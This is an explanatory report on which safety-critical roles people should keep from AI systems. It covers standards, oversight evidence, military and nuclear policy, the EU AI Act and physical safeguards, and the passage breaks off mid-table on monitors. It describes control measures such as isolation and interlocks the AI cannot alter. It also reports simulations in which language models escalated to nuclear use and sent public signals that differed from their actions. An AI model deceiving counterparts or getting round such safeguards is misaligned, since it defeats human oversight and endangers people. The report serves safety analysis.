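The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report came out, which rules out relying on it at any level except D.

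If the relief valve is the safety function, the AI system at the tank is at level C, because the better its recommendations are, the less often the valve has to open. TR 5469 gives nearly the same example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

People can disagree about the level even after reading the definitions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces to enhance operator awareness* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a similar system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. When hydrogen leaks, the AI system estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty, so that operators can act before the gas becomes flammable. If they don't, a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic triggers.

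Flehmig and colleagues put their system at level D because the shutdown works whatever the AI forecasts. But the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, and a falsely reassuring one could lead operators to wait until a shutdown is necessary, which looks more like level C. The classification matters because level D allows Class III technology and a model that keeps learning during operation, neither of which level C allows.

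The AI system and the shutdown system can also share sensors. Flehmig and colleagues accept this, but a sensor that reads too low would then give both systems a false reading, however well engineers had separated the software.

TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is still a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain the requirements, and voting on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples of how to apply them, closed in April 2026. For now, a site has to rely on TR 5469, which offers a way of thinking but few firm requirements. TR 5469 also notes that some existing safety standards forbid AI outright.

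#### The HAIF matrix

Bara rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI system has already done this particular task. A table maps the ratings to one of four tiers or a ban.

- In Tier 1 a person does the work with the AI system's help.
- In Tier 2 the AI system does the work and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it.
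- In Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%.
- In Tier 4 the AI system works alone within set limits, and people audit it from time to time.
- "AI-restricted" means that the team keeps AI out of the task.

Work at the tank is high-consequence because an error could kill someone. Under Bara's table, unproven AI systems may not do such work, and a new system has no record there. With an established record, the system could reach Tier 1 or 2, depending on how easily the operator can verify its recommendations. It could not go beyond Tier 2, however good its record.

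An AI system must complete at least three work cycles without a critical error to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, but a single critical error demotes it immediately. Any team member can also demote it without asking permission, which is a good rule for a hazardous site.

Read literally, however, the rules would never let an unproven system start high-consequence work. It can improve its rating only through evidence from lower tiers, but it isn't allowed into any tier for such work until it is proven. A site can get around this by collecting the evidence in simulation, or by recording the system's recommendations without showing them to the operator. Bara designed the method for office teams, hasn't tested it in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates, so a site should be more willing to adopt its questions than its thresholds.

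#### Where the schemes disagree

| Arrangement at the tank | Four regions | Usage level | HAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI system, operator has 20 minutes to check | Three | C | Banned |
| The same system after a long, good record | Three | C | Tier 1 or 2 |
| The same system, operator has two minutes | Four | C | Banned, if the lack of time makes the result hard to verify |
| AI opens the valve itself | Four | C with an independent relief valve, A1 if venting is the safety function | Not allowed |

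The regulators' regions depend on the time available but not on the system's record. The usage level depends on the relief valve but is the same whether the operator has 20 minutes or two. Of the three, only Bara's matrix has a separate rating for experience, but it doesn't include a relief valve that would contain a mistake unless the site considers the valve when rating the consequence.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the AI system may open the valve. Bara would not allow it, however good the evidence. The regulators and TR 5469 leave it possible in principle, if the AI works properly or something more robust contains its failures. This seems right, because a ban would be hard to defend at a site where the pressure sometimes rises faster than a person can respond. But while the relief valve protects the tank if the AI system vents too late, it doesn't protect a worker standing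 beside the vent if the system vents at the wrong moment. The site should therefore classify those two failures separately.

### Does keeping a person in the loop help?

When a scheme gives an uncomfortable answer, the usual remedy is to add human oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes three forms of it. A person *in* the loop, such as the operator at the tank, takes part in decisions as the system makes them. A person *on* the loop watches and steps in when necessary, and a person *in command* keeps the final say over the system and its purpose.

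Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that current approaches rely too much on people as the last barrier and simply assume that they can do the job. TR 5469 adds that a person in the loop sometimes reduces the risk too little and can introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't see why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over.

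#### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

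| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The last two rows are the most useful for a site. Adding an AI system improved the results when the person was the more accurate of the two, but adding a person made them worse when the AI system was more accurate.

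One set of experiments in the analysis shows how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks, and people made the final decision in both. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for the many designs that depend on explanations.

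The findings don't prove that the site should remove its operator. The experiments varied widely, and the laboratory tasks may not resemble industrial work. The scores also don't show who prevents disasters. Suppose the AI system at the tank makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, one of which would send gas over a work crew. The operator stops that one, misses the other 19 mistakes and wrongly delays 15 harmless ventings. Total errors rise from 20 to 34, but nobody dies. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) makes a similar case for keeping people in high-risk work even when the AI is better on average.

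This defence works only if the operator catches the dangerous mistake and her own mistakes have mild consequences. At the tank, the relief valve is a backup if she wrongly delays a venting, but there is no backup if she wrongly approves one. The site could let any one person postpone a venting but require two people to approve it while anyone is working near the vent.

#### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's suggestion when they should have noticed it was wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's grade. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The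 most experienced graded about 82% correctly when it was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

Experience protected them, but not nearly enough. A real system would also be wrong less often than this one, which would give its users even less reason to be suspicious. Bara adds that a language model's text looks polished, so it tends to get less scrutiny than a colleague's draft even though it needs more.

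It might help if the operator wrote down her own decision before seeing the AI system's recommendation. Afroogh and colleagues propose that in complex, high-risk work, people should lead and the AI should look for flaws in their plan. The site could also split the decision, so that the AI system judges the pressure, the operator judges whether anyone is downwind, and venting requires both. Vaccaro and colleagues think splitting tasks this way is promising, but only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed tried it, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

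#### How long it takes to step in

The best-known measurements of takeover time come from cars. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car when prompted. Typical times were around 5 or 6 seconds, and drivers who had been reading were slower. The drivers were in no danger and could take their time, so some would probably react faster in an emergency. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

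The spread in response times matters more to a site than the typical time. If the site allows 6 seconds because that is the average, about half of its operators will be late. The tank's operator has minutes, but she may also have twenty other alarms to deal with. The site should time its own operators in unannounced drills, day and night, and plan for the slow responses.

### What real oversight requires

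In 2022 Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, argued that people cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). This describes many arrangements well. Real oversight is still possible, but it needs at least four things.

**Time.** The operator must be able to notice a problem, check it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. The site should compare the slowest response in drills with the time available in the fastest plausible emergency. Where the operator is too slow, her approval adds no protection, and the site needs an automatic safeguard instead. She also needs enough time for each decision on a normal day. If the AI system makes 60 recommendations an hour and each takes three minutes to check, one operator can check only a third of them.

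**Independent information.** An operator who sees only the AI system's summary can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but can't check whether it is true. At the tank, she needs a pressure gauge that the AI system doesn't use and a camera showing the area around the vent. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked more basic information. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

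**Skill.** The operator should regularly decide without the AI system's help when to vent, as Bara recommends for every task at Tier 2 or above. He also suggests planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. If operators catch all of 30 planted errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of errors like those. They could miss a larger share of real errors, because the planted ones may be easier to spot.

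The operator needs the authority to refuse the AI system's recommendations, and refusing has to be a normal part of the job. If every delay counts against her bonus, she will learn to approve, much as content moderators learn not to skip videos when skipping lowers their scores. The site can check its records for signs that this is happening. If the AI system is wrong about once in 50 recommendations and the operator has approved 500 in a row, she has probably approved about ten bad ones.

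A site that can't provide all four may still want a person at the desk, for example to call for help. But it shouldn't count that person as a safeguard against the AI system's mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

Adding a person who can't prevent an accident wastes a salary and may also leave that person to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. She described how responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what the machine did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

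A death in Arizona shows why blame can be hard to divide. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software sounded an alert only about a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been watching a show on her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which is predictable from Bainbridge's argument. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

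The driver did something wrong, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned her alone to a monotonous watching job that people are known to do badly, and only she was convicted. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that safety depends on the whole system, including its managers and their incentives. They warn that common approaches to AI safety pass responsibility to front-line developers and the people who use the tools.

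Bara's method could make this worse. It requires a named person to accept accountability for everything an AI system produces, including work they never reviewed. His reason is that if only "the process" is responsible, nobody has much incentive to check anything. The named person for the AI system at the tank should be a manager who can change its settings, pay for a second gauge or switch it off. The operator on shift can do none of these things, and should answer only for the checks that the site gave her the means to make.

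An organisation can largely settle who is responsible for a failure before an accident happens. For each way the AI system could fail, the organisation can write down who would be able to notice and how long they would have. If nobody could notice, whoever approved the design is responsible for the failure, and the organisation should write that down too. The site should also record what appeared on the operator's screen and when, because otherwise investigators would have little evidence except the operator's memory and the outcome.

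After an accident in which an operator approved a venting, investigators can put ten other trained operators in a simulator and show them what she saw, without telling them how it ended. If eight of them approve the same venting, disciplining her will not prevent the next accident, and the site should change how it divides the work between the AI system and people. If all ten refuse, it is fair to ask her why she approved it.

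## Which roles do law and policy keep for people?

Governments have kept some decisions for people, or have said that people should make them, so a site can't always divide work between people and AI systems as it likes. These limits vary a lot in how binding they are. Courts can enforce laws, while a policy binds the officials who work under it until someone more senior changes it. Advice isn't binding, but a site that ignored it would have more difficulty explaining its decisions after an accident.

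| Decision | Main limits in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | US–China statement of November 2024 | Political commitment |
| Attacking a target in war | International humanitarian law | Law |
| | US Directive 3000.09 | Policy |
| Safety decisions in critical infrastructure | Guidance from nine security agencies | Advice |
| High-risk uses in the European Union | AI Act | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 |

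The limits with the strictest wording are mostly the ones that nobody can enforce.

### Nuclear launch

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported at the time that the Chinese government's account of the meeting included the same point. This was a political statement that gives neither country a right to inspect the other's systems and carries no penalty for breaking it.

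The statement also covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still judge whether a radar signal is a missile and rank the possible responses. A president who has ten minutes and sees only that system's summary still makes the decision but can hardly check the facts behind it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a wider promise to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. That promise is more useful because Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

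Xi met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, twice in autumn 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that neither has any enforcement or verification.

After the second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed on a rule for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the rule, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose a single truck to attack on its own would break the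 first version but not the second. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had already asked both governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. The country under attack might have only minutes to respond and no way to tell whether the attack was ordered or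 caused by a malfunction. Neither government has officially endorsed these ideas.

A treaty looks unlikely for now. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that rivals may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

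### Lethal force

International humanitarian law already binds the parties to a conflict in every attack, including those by machines. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that they must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. No treaty specifically requires a person to choose the targets.

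States came a little closer to an agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026. In September a UN expert group agreed by consensus on elements that a future agreement could contain, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Farge, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block such rules.

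*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch had asked for one year and a mandate to negotiate a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require someone to approve each shot, though people sometimes read it that way. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including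 certain operator-supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, because a salvo can arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot.

The 2023 directive may not last. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline fell in September, so anyone relying on the directive may want to check for a replacement.

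The Pentagon had already revised its separate targeting doctrine in April. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another copy of Bloomberg's reporting. That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, since the reply is about the Pentagon's present use of AI rather than the future systems in the chapter.

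#### When the developer sets the limit

A developer can also keep a role for people by refusing to supply a model for it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

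Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon objected to a supplier making that decision, since an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. The objection is serious, but a developer's refusal does little to limit the armed forces, because the government can choose another supplier. Refusing may still be the developer's only way to avoid vouching for a use it thinks is unsafe. A chemical works that builds on a commercial model may face similar restrictions from its supplier, so it has reason to read the licence before it designs the model's role.

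### Critical infrastructure

For an ordinary site, the clearest rule is in guidance that CISA and eight other security agencies published in December 2025. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the systems that control physical equipment. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can mislead operators by inventing plausible but false information.

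The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to make sure that any process using AI can fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Ignoring this advice is not in itself an offence.

The rule leaves room for some uses of AI. The agencies give language models as their example, and they separately describe small predictive models that already run inside some local controllers, for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. At the gas tank, a site could use a language model to search maintenance records and a narrow model to forecast the pressure and still follow the advice, but it could not let the language model decide whether venting is safe.

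The difficult case is when a language model recommends venting and an operator approves it. If she can't check the recommendation, the site follows the wording of the guidance but loses the protection the guidance was meant to provide.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group includes safety components of certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts, and some of those products themselves. The second covers systems with listed uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

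In critical infrastructure, the list covers safety components used to manage digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also covers systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch crews. It doesn't name mines or chemical works, so an AI system there may be just as dangerous without legally counting as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, make clear that classifying an AI system as high-risk does not prohibit it. They also close two possible loopholes.

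- Adding a person does not change the classification. A gas supplier can't take its AI system off the list by having an operator approve each action, because the system's purpose remains the same. A provider can still claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task.
- Splitting up the system does not help either. If one agent forecasts the pressure, another writes the recommendation and a third sends the command, the Commission would assess the combination according to its overall purpose.

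Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, suspend use if the system presents a serious enough risk, and tell workers before introducing it in their workplace.

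Neither article generally requires a person to make the decision. A system that opens the vent valve itself could comply if someone competent can watch and stop it. This is sensible where the machine has to act quickly, but compliance then depends on the oversight working, which the Act can't ensure just by requiring it.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A gas supplier that installs a system in 2026 therefore has to follow existing safety law but not yet Articles 14 and 26. It would still be wise to buy a system that can meet those articles, since adding logs and a safe stop later may cost more.

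### Should some roles be closed to machines for good?

Under most of the risk-comparison methods in earlier sections, a machine could take any role if the evidence were good enough. Supporters of a fixed ban think some roles should stay with people whatever the evidence shows.

#### Nobody to hold to account

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family in a van. The commander did not choose the target, the programmers could not have predicted the attack, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if nobody can justly be held responsible for such deaths, it is wrong to use the weapon in war.

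One reply is that the law can decide in advance who will be held responsible. Prompt Media reports that the UN holds states and the people involved in using these weapons responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This works well for compensation, which a court can award without finding anyone guilty. It is harder to apply to war crimes, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and the commander may have had neither. A commander named in advance could then be acquitted or made a scapegoat.

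The better reply is to judge the decision to deploy the weapon. Someone who deploys a weapon without knowing what it is likely to attack has acted recklessly even before it fires. States could make that a clear offence, much as a company can hold whoever approved a design responsible for its failures. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to withhold a role from AI systems until someone has accepted responsibility for it, but a weaker reason to withhold it permanently.

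#### A death that no person decided

Another argument for a ban applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A soldier can see that the target is a person and decide to spare him, whereas a machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile does not recognise anyone. On this view, killing with such a machine wrongs even a combatant whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

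Critics answer that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either, and that a civilian has a greater interest in surviving than in who makes the decision. Supporters can reply that a gunner at least chose where to send the shell. They can also point to anti-personnel mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim and which most states banned by treaty in 1997. (Five European countries bordering Russia or its ally Belarus have since decided to leave that treaty, so even a fixed ban lasts only as long as governments want it.)

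The argument is weak in industrial settings, because an AI system that opens the wrong valve may kill someone but does not choose who dies. Ranking emergency calls comes closer to making that choice, because putting one caller first can mean that another dies waiting.

#### A machine that can hold fire

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued for comparing machines with soldiers. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has identified a weapon, even if the enemy destroys it while it waits. It also won't shoot out of anger or revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

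If such a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. For example, if soldiers kill four civilians in every 100 attacks and the machine would kill three, a ban would lead to one more death per 100 attacks, which its supporters would have to justify to the victim's family.

The best reply from the ban's supporters is that a remotely operated machine can hold fire too, because its operator is in no danger. The principle of unnecessary risk supports moving soldiers out of danger, which doesn't require removing them from the decision to fire. Arkin's supporters can answer that an enemy can jam the radio link and that a remote operator still gets tired and angry. Autonomous machines would then keep a real but smaller advantage, which has to come from better judgement, and nobody has yet shown that in combat. The ban's supporters can add that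 commanders may order attacks more often when attacks are safer. In the example, the machine's advantage disappears once commanders order a third more attacks.

Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines meet the required standard, so he and the campaigners might agree for years on what to do. They disagree about whether any evidence would be enough to end the ban.

A ban is also simpler to state than a comparison, and makes it harder for governments to rationalize an exception. But it is no easier to check, because a remotely flown drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which satellite images cannot show.

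#### A worst case that nobody can estimate

Machines can be barred from ordering nuclear launches on the grounds that their safety can't practically be shown, without relying on arguments about dignity or blame. By the rule of three, showing that a machine would order a mistaken launch less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. When a site lacks evidence that a system is safe, it can usually reduce the system's authority until the worst possible loss is tolerable. That is impossible here because the role is the authority to cause an intolerable loss.

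Those who defend comparing AI systems with people can fairly point out that people lack such evidence too. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about 80 years, but that record is compatible with an average of one mistaken launch every 27 years. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but another officer might have reported an attack. In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles could leave leaders too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system for retaliation.

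When nobody can estimate either risk, it makes sense to ask what the machine would add. A president is no safer for leaving the decision to an AI system, so the usual reason for sending a machine, to keep people out of danger, doesn't apply. A country whose submarines can survive an attack can also wait before responding, which gives people time to discover that a warning is false. Better protection for communications and leaders would address much of Lowther and McGiffin's worry without automating the decision. The case for a ban on machine launch is therefore strong even without a reliable estimate of how often people would make the wrong decision.

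The same reasoning does not justify permanent bans in industry, where engineers can test the equipment, such as a relief valve, that can limit the worst case. The nine agencies based their advice on the reliability of AI, so better evidence of reliability could justify changing that advice.

### What crisis simulations can show

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in the role that governments say they will keep for people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not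 have to match, so a model could promise restraint and still attack. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when it was losing badly. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

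These results don't show that an AI system in a real command centre would use nuclear weapons 95% of the time. With only 21 games, the true rate in this simulation could plausibly be as low as about 76%. Payne chose the scenarios, the available actions and the instructions to the models, all of which affect the rate. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, or imitated the thrillers and strategy books in their training data. No people played the same games, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Developers have since released newer models.

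A bad result in these games, as on any benchmark, can still be a reason to reject a model for such a role or for advising whoever holds it. Even if the models escalated only because they took the crisis for a game, their behavior would still be a concern, because a model that can't reliably tell the two apart could mistake a real crisis for a game. The effect of the deadline matters most, because a real nuclear crisis would almost certainly have one, and an evaluator who had run only open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be cautious.

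A chemical works can run the same kind of test on an AI adviser, using emergencies from its own site. It should give the adviser the same leak scenario twice, once with an hour to respond and once with three minutes, put experienced operators through both versions, and compare their recommendations with the adviser's.

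## Which safeguards must be in place, and when should the role be withdrawn?

Suppose the site with the gas tank lets its AI system open the vent valve itself, because the pressure sometimes rises too fast for an operator to respond. Some of the system's decisions will be wrong, so the site needs safeguards that keep wrong decisions from hurting anyone. It must also decide in advance when to withdraw the system from this role.

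*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, sets out three claims a site can make about an AI system's failures: the failures do no harm, something else prevents the harm, or the system removes bigger risks than it creates. Most safeguards support the second claim.

### Operating limits and physical bounds

Written operating limits keep people from using a system in conditions that nobody has tested. For the tank, they might specify version 4 of the software, this tank only, outdoor temperatures from −10 to 35 °C and pressures below 9 bar. Adelard wants normal operation to stay where the plant is safe and the supplier's tests show that the system works. The tank is safe up to 10 bar, but if the supplier tested the system only up to 9 bar, the pressure limit should be 9 bar.

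The limits should state how often unusual conditions may occur as well as which values are permitted, because a model usually performs best in the conditions that were most common in its training data. If the data included three freezing days and next winter brings sixty, the system will spend two months in conditions it has little data on, even if every day is within the permitted values.

Conventional hardware protects against commands that are extreme or make no sense. A plate with a small hole, fitted inside the vent pipe, restricts the flow of gas even if the AI system orders the valve fully open. A timer could stop the valve from moving more than once every five minutes, which helps because an AI system's output can swing back and forth while its input barely changes.

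The site then has to show that every permitted output is safe, both alone and in combination with others. For example, two vents may each be safe when fully open but together release more gas than the wind can carry away. As Adelard points out, a random number generator behind the same bounds would be just as safe, so showing safety doesn't by itself justify using AI. The site also has to show that the AI system does the job better than something simpler.

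### A safety function the AI system can't alter

Some dangerous commands look normal. Releasing a little gas is harmless when the yard is empty but could kill a mechanic working beside the vent. An interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds, can prevent such an accident. At the tank, it would hold the vent valve shut whenever a detector senses somebody nearby. It would also sound an alarm so the person can leave before the relief valve opens at 10 bar.

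The AI system must have no way to change the interlock. CISA and the other agencies list bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of bringing AI into industrial control. The site could put the interlock on its own circuit with no network connection, and let technicians change its settings only with a key at the cabinet.

#### When both use the same sensor

Call each occasion when somebody is near the vent a demand. Suppose the AI system wrongly orders a release on 1 demand in 100, and the interlock fails on 1 in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the chance that both happen on the same demand is

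1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000.

With two demands a day, gas would reach somebody about once in 137 years.

Now suppose that one AI error in ten happens because a faulty detector reports an empty yard. If the interlock uses the same detector, it fails on all of those occasions. In general, if the AI system errs with probability *p*, the interlock fails by itself with probability *q*, and a share *β* of AI errors has a cause that also disables the interlock, the chance that both fail is

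*p*[*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*].

| Arrangement | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 1 demand in 100,000 |
| One AI error in 10 has a shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with an interlock ten times as reliable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One AI error in 100 has a shared cause | About 1 in 9,100 |

With the shared detector, gas would reach somebody about once every 16 months. A better interlock would barely change this, because almost all the remaining danger comes from the detector.

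Shared causes would at most double the original risk if they accounted for no more than about one AI error in 1,000. Confirming that rate would take the site about 400 years, because by the rule of three it would need about 3,000 AI errors, none from a shared cause. The site therefore has to rely on design, making the AI system and the interlock work in different ways, as CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend. If the AI system uses a camera, the site could give the interlock a heat sensor with a separate cable and power supply, then look for anything that could still disable both, such as a fire.

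### Isolation and least authority

Isolation limits what an attacker, or the AI system itself, can reach from the computer the system runs on. CISA and the other agencies prefer that the plant push copies of its data to the AI system and that the system have no standing connection back into the plant. Where data has to cross to a business network, they recommend a one-way link.

That works well for a system that only gives advice. A system that operates a valve needs a path back, but the site can restrict that path to two messages, "open" and "close", for one valve. The agencies also suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without continuous internet access. If it can't, a broken connection could stop the venting.

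Least authority limits what the system can do with the connections it keeps. Operators can identify which permissions to remove by assuming that an adversary already controls the system. The system should also have its own login, since the agencies want logs to distinguish it from people and other machines. If it shares a login with staff, investigators may be unable to tell who opened the valve, and nobody can cut off the system without locking out the staff.

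### Monitoring the system and the plant

Monitors are for failures that develop while the system is running. Adelard describes three kinds.

| Monitor | What it would check at the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
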